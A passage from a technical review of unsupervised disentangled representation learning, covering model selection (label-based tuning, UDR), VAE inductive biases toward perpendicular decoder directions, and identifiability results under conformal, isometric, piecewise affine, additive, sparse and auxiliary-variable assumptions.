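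The other option was to tune on a labelled data set and reuse the settings elsewhere. In each of 10,000 trials, Locatello and colleagues picked a seed, a score and a data set at random, and found the objective and strength that did best for that seed. They then compared a model trained with those settings and a new seed against a randomly chosen model. The table gives the share of trials in which the model with the selected settings did at least as well as the random one. Choosing settings at random would give about 50%.

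| Where the comparison took place | 2019 study | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Same score, same data set | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Different score, same data set | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Same score, different data set | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different score, different data set | 54.9% | 52.7% |

The first row shows that settings that work well for one seed tend to work well for another, but finding those settings requires labels for the data set of interest. Without these labels, most of the advantage disappears. Settings transferred well between dSprites and Color-dSprites, which contain the same shapes, but not consistently between other pairs of data sets. Even if settings transferred perfectly, the user would still have 50 runs of varying quality and no way to tell which were good.

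Researchers have continued to use labels for model selection. *L-VAE* (2025), which proposes a VAE that learns β, chose the settings for all its models by the highest BetaVAE score. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) also tuned with the true factors and called this "oracle validation", arguing that it separates what an architecture can do from the problem of selection. This is a reasonable way to compare architectures, but a user without labels should not expect the same scores. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) avoided labels by training ten seeds and reporting the one with the lowest reconstruction error, and acknowledged that this was a best-case protocol. Reconstruction error was one of the quantities that failed to predict disentanglement in the 2019 study, so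 the chosen seed may not be the best disentangled of the ten.

### Selecting by agreement between runs

In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019), Duan, Matthey and colleagues proposed a way to select models without labels. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), is based on the idea that disentangled representations are all alike, while entangled ones differ from each other. If so, a run that resembles others at the same setting is probably a good one. They train several seeds at each setting and score each run by its median similarity to other runs. Users typically compare between 5 and 50 runs, according to *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020), which builds on UDR.

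UDR's comparison of two runs ignores the order and sign of coordinates but penalises rotation. For each coordinate in one run, UDR takes the strongest similarity r to any coordinate in the other run and divides r² by the sum of all that coordinate's similarities. A coordinate with a similarity of 0.9 to one partner and zero to the rest contributes 0.9, while one with a similarity of 0.6 to each of two partners and zero to the rest contributes only 0.36/1.2 = 0.3. UDR leaves out coordinates that the model has effectively switched off.

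Duan and colleagues expect good runs to agree because VAE training tends to make each hidden variable change the image in a direction perpendicular to the others. Different factors usually change the image by different amounts. Moving a shape, for instance, alters more pixels than resizing it. Perpendicular directions with unequal effects are unique up to order and sign, so runs that reach this state should match. The argument doesn't cover the case where two factors have equal effects, as horizontal and vertical position may. Rotating them gives another perpendicular pair, and this local argument provides no reason to prefer the original.

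In tests on 5,400 models, many from the 2019 study, the UDR ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with the rankings from four label-based scores. Comparing runs across settings as well as within them raised this to 0.60. The label-based scores correlated with one another at 0.67, only slightly more than UDR correlated with them. UDR also worked with few runs. For β-VAEs on dSprites, its correlation with the BetaVAE score was 0.51 with five comparisons per model and 0.61 with 45.

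UDR is progress on a problem that Locatello and colleagues had left unsolved, and they accept in the journal version of their paper that it may help to select stable settings. But if only one seed in 50 recovers the true factors, that run resembles none of the others and receives a low score. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, along with a bias towards models that recover only some of the factors.

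A deeper limitation is that UDR measures statistical identifiability, while disentangling the true factors requires structural identifiability. For example, UDR would rank runs highly if they all shared a bias towards the white square's edges. Duan and colleagues regard some of this freedom from the labelled factors as an advantage. Colour can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, and a label-based score penalises a model that learns the description the labels don't use. That is a fair defence if a user wants any stable, compositional description, but a user who wants the factors that generated the data needs evidence beyond agreement between runs. Correlations with label-based scores provide that evidence for dSprites and Shapes3D, but cannot do so for a data set whose factors nobody knows.

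Researchers have since applied UDR beyond images. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses a version of it to choose the sparsity level and learning rate, scoring each setting by the median MCC between pairs of runs. Reconstruction error sometimes rose sharply at nearby settings while the MCC remained acceptable, so agreement between runs would be a poor guide on its own to how well such a model fits.

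### Independent samples, correlated means

During training, the decoder receives random samples from the encoder's distribution, whereas the representation is that distribution's mean. Locatello and colleagues also compared the dependence between dimensions in the two by fitting a Gaussian to each over 10,000 images and computing its total correlation. As regularisation grew stronger, total correlation generally fell for the samples but rose for the means, with substantial increases for β-VAE and β-TCVAE.

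DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises correlations between means, kept these correlations low. But a fitted Gaussian captures only linear correlation. When the researchers measured mutual information, which also captures nonlinear dependence, it increased with regularisation strength even for DIP-VAE-I.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, explained how samples can look independent when means do not. Their example has two means, μ₁ with variance 1 and μ₂ = 0.1μ₁, which are perfectly correlated and so have infinite total correlation. If the encoder adds noise of variance 0.01 to the first and 1 to the second, both samples have variance 1.01. Their covariance is still 0.1, so the noise reduces their correlation to about 0.1 and their total correlation to about 0.005.

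More generally, Cheng and colleagues proved for Gaussian means that if the noise variances stay between fixed positive limits, the total correlation of the samples has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the total correlation of the means. An objective that penalises only the samples can therefore leave the means arbitrarily dependent. When they added a penalty on the noise, the total correlation of the means fell sharply.

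It is less clear how much harm the mismatch does. In the example, μ₂ barely varies, so the model has almost switched off the corresponding hidden variable. The correlation between μ₂ and μ₁ is therefore little evidence of how the active variables divide up the factors. Removing the correlation would not guarantee disentanglement either, given Theorem 1.

### Does disentanglement make later learning easier?

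One argument for disentangled representations is that a later model should need fewer examples to learn from them. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation. They measured efficiency as accuracy with 100 examples divided by accuracy with 10,000. Representations with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient. The main exception was Shapes3D, where boosted decision trees did better with few examples when trained on representations with higher DCI and MIG scores.

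This is weaker evidence than the variance analysis. Some AnnealedVAE models had a high ratio on Scream-dSprites because they were inaccurate with any number of examples. Few of the models were well disentangled, as Locatello and colleagues point out, so the test could not show much about what good disentanglement would achieve. Predicting each factor separately also makes little use of how a representation arranges them.

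Results on other tasks were more encouraging. The journal version cites evidence that disentanglement reduces the number of examples needed for abstract visual reasoning, where a model must work out how factors change across a sequence of images, so it concludes only that disentanglement does not *necessarily* improve efficiency. Duan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.56 between UDR scores and how efficiently a reinforcement-learning agent used its data. The agent with the best representation needed about 66% fewer steps to reach a 90% success rate than the agent with the worst. Such correlations do not establish that disentanglement was the cause, because a representation that separates the factors well may also contain more information about them.

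### When the scores disagree

Much of the material added in the journal version is about the disentanglement scores. A FactorVAE model and a DIP-VAE-I model, both trained on Shapes3D, look about equally disentangled when one compares how their images change as their coordinates vary. But the FactorVAE model has a higher MIG (0.66 versus 0.33) and a lower DCI Disentanglement score (0.77 versus 0.94).

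The two scores penalise different faults. MIG falls when several coordinates share one factor, as when a model stores position twice. It does not fall merely because one coordinate mixes several factors. DCI Disentanglement detects that fault, which matters most for the definition used here. Rankings also change with the method of estimating how strongly a coordinate relates to a factor, even if the rest of the calculation stays the same. Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI calculation, ideally with two different estimates of those relations. The 37% average in the variance analysis combines scores for different properties, so a reader who cares about only one property will find its own score more useful. For DCI Disentanglement in the 2019 study, the objective explains about 40% of the variance, the strength 33% and the seed 27%.

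### Limits and later checks

Locatello and colleagues acknowledge the main restrictions: they tested only convolutional networks and varied only one setting per objective, within ranges chosen beforehand, such as β from 1 to 16 for the β-VAE. With a wider range, that setting would probably have explained a larger share of the variance, and some objectives might have done better outside their range. All models used a batch size of 64, far below the 400 originally used for DIP-VAE and the 2,048 used for β-TCVAE, though earlier tests suggested that small batches did little harm to β-TCVAE.

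The images were simple and mostly synthetic, with a few discrete factors that were independent and uniformly distributed. Real photographs rarely meet these conditions. MPI3D, the data set added in 2020, contains real images, but they show a robotic arm in a controlled setting. Testing on independent factors arguably makes the negative results more convincing, since objectives that encourage independence should do best on such data.

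Smaller experiments have since repeated the comparison between seeds. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), DCI scores for β-VAEs on dSprites ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 depending on the seed, and those for DIP-VAE-II from 0.096 to 0.314. Scores for FactorVAE and β-TCVAE varied little, so how much the seed matters seems to depend on both the objective and the data.

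*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) compares older VAEs with newer methods over ten seeds. On Shapes3D, FactorVAE had a mean DCI score of 0.611 and β-TCVAE 0.613, with spreads between seeds of 0.082 and 0.114. The choice between those two hardly matters, much as the 2019 results would suggest. But the paper's own method, which relies on a different inductive bias, averaged 0.837, and on the harder MPI3D it scored 0.458 against about 0.24 for both VAEs. The 37% from 2019 therefore applies to six closely related objectives, and a method with a different bias can make a larger difference. The new method's scores still varied between seeds, with a spread of 0.105 on Shapes3D, about as wide as β-TCVAE's.

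## Restricting how the factors produce the data

A VAE's ideal objective does not change when the hidden variables are rotated, yet the hidden variables of trained VAEs line up with the true factors far more often than chance would predict. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traced this to a simplification in the encoder. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean and a separate noise level for every hidden variable, so the covariance matrix of its noise is diagonal. Programmers probably chose this form for convenience, but it means that rotated solutions no longer score equally. Rotating noise that has unequal levels makes its components correlated, and a diagonal encoder cannot produce correlated noise.

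### How diagonal noise selects directions

Let cⱼ be the change in the decoded image per unit change in hidden variable j. These vectors are the columns of the decoder's Jacobian, its matrix of partial derivatives. If the encoder adds independent noise of variance σⱼ² to each variable, the noise causes an expected squared error in the image of roughly

Σⱼ σⱼ² ‖cⱼ‖².

The VAE's penalty term includes −log σⱼ² for each variable in use, so it grows as the noise shrinks. This limits the encoder's total precision, and the encoder does best to give most of it to the variables that affect the image most. The remaining error then depends on the product of the lengths ‖c₁‖ ‖c₂‖ ⋯. Rotating the hidden variables changes this product but not the volume of the box whose edges are the vectors cⱼ. For a given volume, the product is smallest when the edges are perpendicular, so noise causes the least error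 when each hidden variable changes the image in a direction perpendicular to the others.

Rolínek and colleagues give the example of a decoder that turns two hidden variables x and y into the three outputs 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. The squared lengths of its columns are 50 and 3. If σₓσᵧ = 1, the lowest achievable error is 2√(50 × 3) ≈ 24.5. Rotating the hidden variables by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the lowest error to 52.4, although the decoder can still produce exactly the same outputs. (The original columns are not quite perpendicular. The best rotation would bring the error down to 23.2.)

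Principal component analysis (PCA) also finds perpendicular directions, choosing those along which the data vary most. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) proved in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that a linear VAE with a simplified objective finds the same directions as PCA, and *Disentangling Disentanglement* (2024) also presents the linear case as proven. PCA's directions match the true factors only if the true mixing has perpendicular columns. If two factors change the data along directions 60 degrees apart, PCA cannot recover both, but linear ICA can if the factors are not Gaussian.

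To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues built a β-VAE whose encoder could produce correlated noise, which restores the symmetry between rotations. They measured how far each decoder was from having perpendicular columns (zero means exactly perpendicular) and how well each model disentangled the factors, using a variant of MIG. On dSprites, the ordinary β-VAE had a distance of 0.76 and a score of 0.33. With correlated noise allowed, the distance rose to 1.73, close to the 1.86 of a random decoder, and the score fell to 0.12. A plain autoencoder, which has no noise, scored 0.09. Among β-VAEs that differed only in restart and training length, those with more nearly perpendicular columns also disentangled better.

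This is good evidence for the mechanism, since the control changed only the form of the noise. The proof is narrower because it holds the rest of the objective constant, optimises only the noise levels and the local rotation, and assumes that each hidden variable is either nearly noise-free or switched off. For at least 90% of training in the experiments, the penalty was within 3% of the simplified form this assumption gives.

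### Small changes that mislead a VAE

If a VAE is biased toward perpendicular directions, its success depends on whether the true factors have perpendicular effects. Zietlow and colleagues tested this by altering images while leaving the factors intact. They trained several β-VAEs on the same data and picked the most entangled and the most disentangled. They trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image, so that the entangled model could reconstruct the images more easily and the disentangled one less easily. The pattern changed no pixel by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size.

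The table gives mean MIG scores over ten seeds.

| Model | dSprites: original | Altered | Noise | Shapes3D: original | Altered | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

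The result is clear on Shapes3D, where every VAE lost more than half its score on the altered images and none lost anything from random noise. The evidence is weaker on dSprites, because noise alone also lowered the VAEs' scores, and it lowered FactorVAE's score more than the designed pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the noise hid minor factors such as orientation, which change few pixels.

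The last two rows show methods that learn from sequences of images. PCL is not a VAE, and its scores hardly changed, so the altered images must still have contained enough information to separate the factors. SlowVAE has a proof of identifiability, but its scores fell with those of the other VAEs. Its success on the original images evidently depended heavily on their local structure as well as on the assumption in its proof.

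Retuning the regularisation strength recovered some of the lost performance, but mostly at settings where the models began to switch off variables they needed. The patterns were designed to defeat a β-VAE, so the experiment does not show how often natural images have the same effect. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the structure that VAEs rely on.

### Perpendicular effects as an assumption about the world

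Gresele and colleagues prefer perpendicular directions for a different reason. They object to the rival models on the principle that the parts of a natural process should not carry information about one another. They therefore treat each column of the mixing function's Jacobian, which describes the influence of one factor on the observation, as a separate mechanism, and require the columns to be perpendicular. They call this approach independent mechanism analysis (IMA).

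The penalty for violating the requirement at a point z is

c_IMA = Σₖ log ‖∂g/∂zₖ‖ − log |det J|,

where J is the Jacobian of g. With two factors whose effects meet at an angle θ, this equals −log sin θ. It is zero at 90 degrees, about 0.35 at 45 degrees, and grows without limit as the directions merge. As *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) points out, reordering the factors or stretching each one separately leaves the average penalty unchanged, so the penalty cannot resolve those ambiguities and does not pretend to.

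Darmois's construction generally fails this test because it builds the components one at a time, which makes the Jacobian triangular. A triangular matrix can have perpendicular columns only if it is diagonal, so the construction passes only when each observed variable depends on a single component.

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, connected this criterion to VAEs. They consider a decoder whose output noise has variance 1/γ² and let γ grow. They prove that the best encoder then approximately inverts the decoder, and that the VAE's objective for an image x approaches

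log p(x) − c_IMA.

A VAE of this kind maximises an objective that differs from the likelihood, and the gap between the two penalises decoders whose Jacobian columns are not perpendicular. If the Jacobian of the true mixing function has perpendicular columns, the VAE can fit the data and also avoid the penalty. Otherwise it must balance fitting the data against reducing the penalty.

They checked the formula by fixing a decoder that violated the condition and training only the encoder. As γ increased, the VAE's objective approached the penalised likelihood rather than the plain one. They then mixed three uniformly distributed factors with a Möbius transform, a nonlinear map that preserves angles. As γ increased, the penalty fell and the MCC (the matched correlation between learned and true factors) rose. The MCC decreased when they added a linear map after the transform so that the columns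 were no longer perpendicular.

The last experiment used images of simple shapes that varied in horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. The best VAE recovered these factors with correlations of 0.996, 0.989, 0.933 and 0.989. It was an ordinary VAE, but the test was favourable. The prior belonged to the same family (Beta distributions) as the true factors, and Reizinger and colleagues left out shape and rotation because discrete factors and symmetric objects cause difficulties. They suspect that their VAEs succeeded because the mixing function met the IMA condition, and that the data in the 2019 study did not meet it. Their proof requires as many observed variables as factors, but images never have equal numbers of the two.

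The white square from earlier sections shows how this bias can lead to the wrong factors. Moving the square to the right brightens its right edge and darkens its left, while enlarging it brightens all four edges. The contributions from the left and right edges cancel in the inner product, so the two effects are perpendicular. If the program had instead sampled the positions of the left and right edges, their effects would overlap, because the square's height equals its width and moving either edge also moves the top and bottom. A VAE would be biased towards centre and size in both cases, even though the true factors in the second case are the edge positions.

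### From perpendicular columns to preserved angles

Perpendicular columns rule out many rival models, but not always all of them. Buchholz and colleagues found exceptions when the data have a rotationally symmetric distribution. For instance, points spread evenly over a globe can be described by latitude and longitude, which are independent and have grid lines that cross at right angles. If we tilt the globe's axis, the new latitude and longitude have the same properties, yet each mixes the old ones. We therefore can't recover the original pole from the distribution of points.

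Buchholz and colleagues regard such cases as exceptional and conjecture that, for typical mixing functions with perpendicular columns, the factors are identifiable up to order and a separate stretching of each. They prove the weaker result that if the mixing function is known near the boundary of the factors' range, no gradual change to it in the interior can preserve both the distribution of the data and the perpendicular columns. Without the requirement of perpendicular columns, infinitely many gradual changes preserve the distribution, including twists like the one described earlier. Their result does not rule out other mixing functions that meet both conditions but cannot be reached by gradual change.

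The stronger assumption that the mixing is conformal gives a full result. A conformal map preserves angles locally, so near any point it looks like a rotation combined with a uniform scaling. The columns of its Jacobian are perpendicular and equal in length, though the length may vary from place to place. For three or more factors, Buchholz and colleagues prove that conformal mixing identifies independent factors up to order, sign, shift and a common scale, provided that at most one is Gaussian and their densities are reasonably smooth. For two factors, their proof covers distributions on bounded intervals whose densities stay between two positive constants. If the analyst also allows each factor to be stretched separately before the conformal map, that stretching becomes part of the ambiguity.

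Conformal maps are rare when the data have the same number of dimensions as the factors. Liouville proved in the nineteenth century that the only ones in three or more dimensions are shifts, rotations, reflections, uniform scalings and inversions, which swap the inside and outside of a sphere. There are many more conformal maps when a few factors produce an image with thousands of pixels.

Even so, simple images can violate the assumption. One example is an image of a rectangle whose horizontal position, width and height all vary. Moving the rectangle sideways changes the pixels along its vertical edges, so the effect is larger for tall rectangles. Changing its height changes the pixels along its horizontal edges, so that effect is larger for wide ones. The effects of the three factors are perpendicular, so the mixing has perpendicular columns. It is not conformal, however, because the relative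 sizes of the effects differ from image to image, and stretching each factor separately cannot make them equal.

Requiring the map to preserve volume, by contrast, does not make the factors identifiable. Buchholz and colleagues prove that many rival solutions remain even when the analyst knows the factors' distribution. They compare volume-preserving maps to an incompressible fluid, which one can stir in endless ways, and conformal maps to something much closer to a rigid solid. In d dimensions, volume preservation places one condition on the Jacobian at each point, whereas conformality places d(d + 1)/2 − 1.

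Reizinger and colleagues conjecture that a VAE would favour conformal decoders if its encoder added equal noise to every hidden variable. If they are right, this small change to a standard design could replace a bias that lacks a full guarantee of identifiability with one for which identifiability has been proved.

### Preserved distances and the moving square

A stronger assumption is that small changes of equal size in the factors produce changes of equal size in the data, whatever their starting point or direction. A map from factors to data with this property is called a local isometry. The rival factors in the 2019 theorem violate this assumption. In the earlier example with two uniform factors, raising z₁ from 0.50 to 0.84 moved the rival coordinates a distance of 0.37 when z₂ was 0.50, but only 0.31 when z₂ was 0.84.

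Nelson and colleagues use the white square to show why an image could meet the condition. If the square's size is fixed at 10 by 10 pixels, shifting it one pixel to the right turns a column of 10 black pixels white on its right side and a column of 10 white pixels black on its left. The shift flips 20 pixels wherever the square is, as long as it stays inside the frame.

In the continuous version, a square with half-side r moves by a small distance ε. It gains a strip of width ε and height 2r on one side and loses an identical strip on the other, so the changed area is

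2 × 2r × ε = 4rε.

The position p does not appear in this expression, so the small steps between p₀ and p₁ add up to 4r|p₁ − p₀|, which is proportional to the distance the square has travelled. A learner that compares only neighbouring images can therefore lay them out along a line with the right spacing. The steps must be small because once the 10-pixel square has moved more than its own width, the old and new squares no longer overlap, and the images differ in 200 pixels however far it has gone.

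The Euclidean distance between two black and white images is the square root of the area that changed. It therefore grows with the square root of the shift, and the map has no ordinary derivative. Blurring the edges slightly fixes this by making the distance grow in proportion to small shifts, at a rate that is still the same for every position.

With two factors, assuming an isometry leaves their rotation undetermined. Suppose the images show a bar of fixed height instead of a square, and its centre p and half-width w vary. Moving and widening the bar both change the pixels along its left and right edges, by equal amounts and in perpendicular directions in pixel space, so the map from (p, w) to blurred images preserves distances up to a constant. The map from the positions of the two edges, (p − w, p + w), does too, because apart from scale they are a 45-degree rotation of (p, w). Distances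 therefore can't determine which pair is the true one, but independence can. If the program draws p and w independently from uniform distributions, the edge positions depend on each other, and linear ICA will return the centre and width. If it draws the two edges independently instead, linear ICA will return the edges.

Horan, Richardson and Weiss, in *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?* (2021), proved that the factors can be recovered in general if they are independent and non-Gaussian and the map from factors to data is a local isometry. Any two distance-preserving descriptions of the same data differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a shift, and linear ICA resolves the rotation. In their experiments, a method that explicitly searched for both properties consistently found the right factors on many kinds of data, while standard deep autoencoders did not. Encouraging autoencoders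 to preserve local distances improved their disentanglement.

Isometry is easy to violate, even with simple movements. When an object moves away from a camera, each further metre changes fewer pixels than the last. Even the square violates isometry once its size varies, since each step flips 40 pixels when the square is 20 pixels wide and 20 when it is 10 pixels wide. Nelson and colleagues describe the map from position and size to images as conformal. As the square gets bigger, the effects of moving it and enlarging it grow by the same factor, given suitable units for size.

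### Near-isometry and a plain autoencoder

Theorem 3 of Nelson and colleagues relaxes exact isometry. It assumes that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the mixing function is smooth, has a smooth inverse, and changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + δ in either direction. If a flexible encoder and decoder are trained to reconstruct the data perfectly, and the decoder's distortion of small distances is also bounded, the encoder recovers the factors up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most ε. Applying linear ICA to the encoder's output then reduces the ambiguity to order and sign, with an error of at most ε′. Both errors depend on δ and on how much the decoder distorts distances, and ε′ also depends on the covariances of the representation and the version of ICA used. The theorem applies to the square if its size stays between two positive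 limits, because this bounds the distortion.

This is a structural result, because the encoder recovers the true factors up to the stated errors. The proof required Nelson and colleagues to assume that both the true mixing function and the decoder have limited distortion. Following a simple recipe suggested by the theorem, they trained ordinary autoencoders, which have no penalty for dependence between coordinates, and applied linear ICA to the learned representations. They varied only the weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to limit how much a decoder stretches distances.

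They tested the recipe on four image data sets and scored modularity, explicitness and compactness. Compactness is the degree to which each factor occupies only one coordinate. Falcor3D contains rendered scenes of a living room, and Isaac3D contains rendered scenes of a kitchen. BioAE is another autoencoder designed for disentanglement. The table gives the modularity scores.

| Model | Average | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
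|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| BioAE | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Autoencoder + ICA | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The recipe's modularity averaged 0.65, against 0.59 for β-VAE, but nearly all of that lead came from Shapes3D. On the other three data sets the two averaged 0.60 and 0.59, and on MPI3D, the only one with real images, the recipe scored below all three specialised models. On average it was slightly ahead of β-VAE on explicitness (0.83 against 0.81) and well behind on compactness (0.40 against 0.55). Linear ICA made a much larger difference, raising average modularity from 0.39 in the first row to 0.65 in the last, as one would expect if a plain autoencoder had already found the factors up to a roughly linear map.

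These are best-case scores, because the researchers used the true factors to select the models. They followed the protocol of an earlier benchmark and took its scores for the three specialised models without rerunning those models. Neither the autoencoder nor ICA needs labels during training, but someone without labels would have to find another way to choose the weight decay and might not reach 0.65. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about distances is hard to test. The benchmark tests only the consequences of that assumption, so a good score is consistent with near-isometry but does not prove it.

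### Piecewise affine mixing

The restrictions so far limit how a smooth map may bend. A different approach uses neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. A network of these units divides the space of hidden variables into regions and applies an affine map (a linear map plus a shift) in each one. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) combines a piecewise affine mixing function with hidden variables that follow a mixture of Gaussians. The mixture can have any number of components, and the learner doesn't need to know how many there are or which one produced each observation.

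An affine map turns a mixture of Gaussians into another mixture of Gaussians, and the exact density of such a mixture in one small region determines the whole mixture. If two models produce the same data, their mixtures must match component by component in a region where both models are affine, and this match gives an affine map from one model's hidden variables to the other's. The hidden variables are therefore determined up to an affine map, provided that different hidden values do not produce the same observation.

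Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, removes that last condition for recovering the mixing function and also allows the function to jump at the borders between regions. Wu instead requires enough asymmetry that no affine map except the identity turns the mixture of hidden variables into itself. Four identical round clusters at the corners of a square violate this condition, because a quarter turn leaves the mixture unchanged. Every region must also have a visible border of its own, and no two combinations of region and cluster may produce the same Gaussian in the data. If the coordinates are also independent within each cluster, then under further conditions the ambiguity shrinks to order, scale and shift.

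The usual VAE prior is a single isotropic Gaussian, which every rotation leaves unchanged, so it does not guarantee that the individual factors are identifiable, even with a ReLU decoder. The assumption that the mixing function is piecewise linear also fails for many real processes. For example, a point on a rotating object follows a circle, which no finite set of straight pieces reproduces exactly.

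These theorems are also limited because they compare exact distributions. A ReLU network with enough linear pieces can approximate almost any smooth alternative, including the entangled models in the 2019 theorem. Even if the network cannot match an alternative's distribution exactly, it may easily come so close that the two models could not be reliably distinguished from a finite sample. The geometric restrictions are less affected by this problem, because a decoder with a firm limit on how much it distorts distances cannot come arbitrarily close to one that exceeds that limit.

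### Separate objects and additive decoders

When a scene contains several objects, a modest goal is to find out which hidden variables belong to which object. Lachapelle and colleagues proposed additive decoders for this purpose in 2023. Each object has its own block of factors, and the image is a sum of separate pictures,

x = g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂) + ⋯,

where z₁ now stands for all the factors of the first object. Moving one object then changes the image by the same amount wherever the others are.

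Mixing factors from different objects would normally destroy this property. If a coordinate combined the positions of two balls, the effect of changing it would depend on the other coordinates, and the image would no longer be a sum with one term per block. An image that depends linearly on the factors remains such a sum after any linear mixing, so the argument requires the dependence to be sufficiently nonlinear. Even then, the factors of one object may remain mixed with each other. For example, a model might separate the left ball from the right ball but describe each ball's position by an arbitrary pair of curved coordinates.

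The assumption fails when objects overlap. Where one ball hides another, each pixel shows the front ball's colour, not the sum of the two balls' colours, so the effect of moving the rear ball depends on where the front one is.

*Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives a single framework for additive decoders, perpendicular columns and part of the work on sparse influence. Its results depend on how the factors act on the data and hold for a broad range of factor distributions, which helps when the factors are correlated, as position and size often are in photographs.

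### Sparse influence and partial recovery

The last restriction concerns which observed variables each factor affects. Suppose one test depends on memory and reading, a second on memory and arithmetic, and a third on reading and arithmetic, which makes six links between factors and tests. If a model replaced memory with a blend of memory and reading, the second test would depend on all three of the model's coordinates, raising the number of links to seven. A learning method that minimizes the number of links would rule out the blend.

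*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several conditions of this kind. Moran and colleagues (2021) used an anchor condition, in which every factor has at least two observed variables that depend on it alone. The three tests do not meet that condition, but they meet a weaker one from Zheng and colleagues (2022), which requires that for each factor, some set of observed variables has only that factor in common. Memory, for example, is the only ability that the first two tests share. Under such conditions, if the mixing is sufficiently nonlinear, the only remaining ambiguities are the order of the factors and a separate stretching of each.

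This approach works poorly for the white square. Almost every pixel that changes as the square moves and grows across its full range depends on both position and size, so no pattern of links separates the two. The approach is more promising for test scores, because each score may depend on only a few causes.

Zheng and colleagues also ask what a learner can recover when the links do not separate every factor. They take two groups of observed variables and divide the factors into those that affect both groups, only the first, or only the second. They prove that a learner can separate these three sets from one another, though factors within a set may stay mixed, and can also recover the pattern of links up to relabelling. Training has to favour fewer links, but the true pattern need not be sparse.

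The theorem is stated without assuming independent factors, but one part of it appears to need that assumption. Suppose the first test depends on memory and reading, and the second on memory alone. A model could replace reading with reading plus the cube of memory. The first test would still depend on two coordinates and the second on one, so counting links would not reveal the change. If memory and reading are independent, the change is detectable because the new coordinate depends on memory. Mixing reading into the memory coordinate is easier to rule out, because the second test would then depend on two coordinates. Without independence, then, the learner can recover the shared factor free of the unshared one, but not the reverse. The same gap affects the claim that a single missing link can be enough to identify a factor in an otherwise complete pattern.

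In experiments on images, Zheng and colleagues added a penalty on the entries of the decoder's Jacobian to encourage fewer links. With three seeds per model, FactorVAE's DCI score rose from 0.484 to 0.575 on Shapes3D, from 0.135 to 0.144 on Cars3D and from 0.345 to 0.384 on MPI3D. Penalising the hidden variables instead, so that fewer are active for each image, lowered all three scores. The gains from the Jacobian penalty were modest compared with the variation between seeds, which was 0.120 for the original FactorVAE on Shapes3D. For a diffusion-based model, the same penalty raised the DCI score on Shapes3D from 0.901 to 0.947 but lowered it on MPI3D from 0.676 to 0.667.

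## Using time segments and other side information

Researchers can leave the mixing function almost unrestricted if they also observe an auxiliary variable, a quantity that changes the distribution of the factors. It might be the time of a recording, an experimental condition or a class label. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes using such variables as the dominant way to regain identifiability.

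### Why more conditions help

Suppose a video shows the white square wobbling around an average position and size. Let p and r now be the deviations from those averages, and assume they are independent Gaussians with mean zero. If both have variance 1, the deviations of the left and right edges, p − r and p + r, are just p and r rotated and rescaled, so we can't tell from the images which pair the program sampled.

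Now suppose the variance of p rises to 4 in a second part of the video. The two edges then tend to move together, with a correlation of 0.6. In a third part, as long as the second, p returns to variance 1 and r rises to 4, so the edges tend to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.6. Position and size remain independent throughout. An analyst who knows where each part begins can therefore reject the edges as the independent factors. An analyst who ignored the parts would find the edges uncorrelated, because the two correlations cancel over the whole video.

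If the program had instead sampled the two edges independently and changed their variances separately, the same reasoning would identify the edges as the factors. The result depends on how the program generated the video, whereas the geometric bias of a VAE favours centre and size in both cases.

The argument extends to nonlinear alternatives. The map T in the 2019 theorem contains the factors' distribution functions, so it produces independent coordinates for one particular distribution. The mixing function stays the same when the auxiliary variable changes, so an alternative must use a single map that produces independent coordinates under every condition. Darmois's construction has the same weakness, because a percentile formula fitted to one condition generally gives dependent components in the next. Each condition adds independence constraints, and with enough sufficiently different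 conditions, only mild ambiguities remain.

### Time-contrastive learning

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a practical method for time series. It has three steps:

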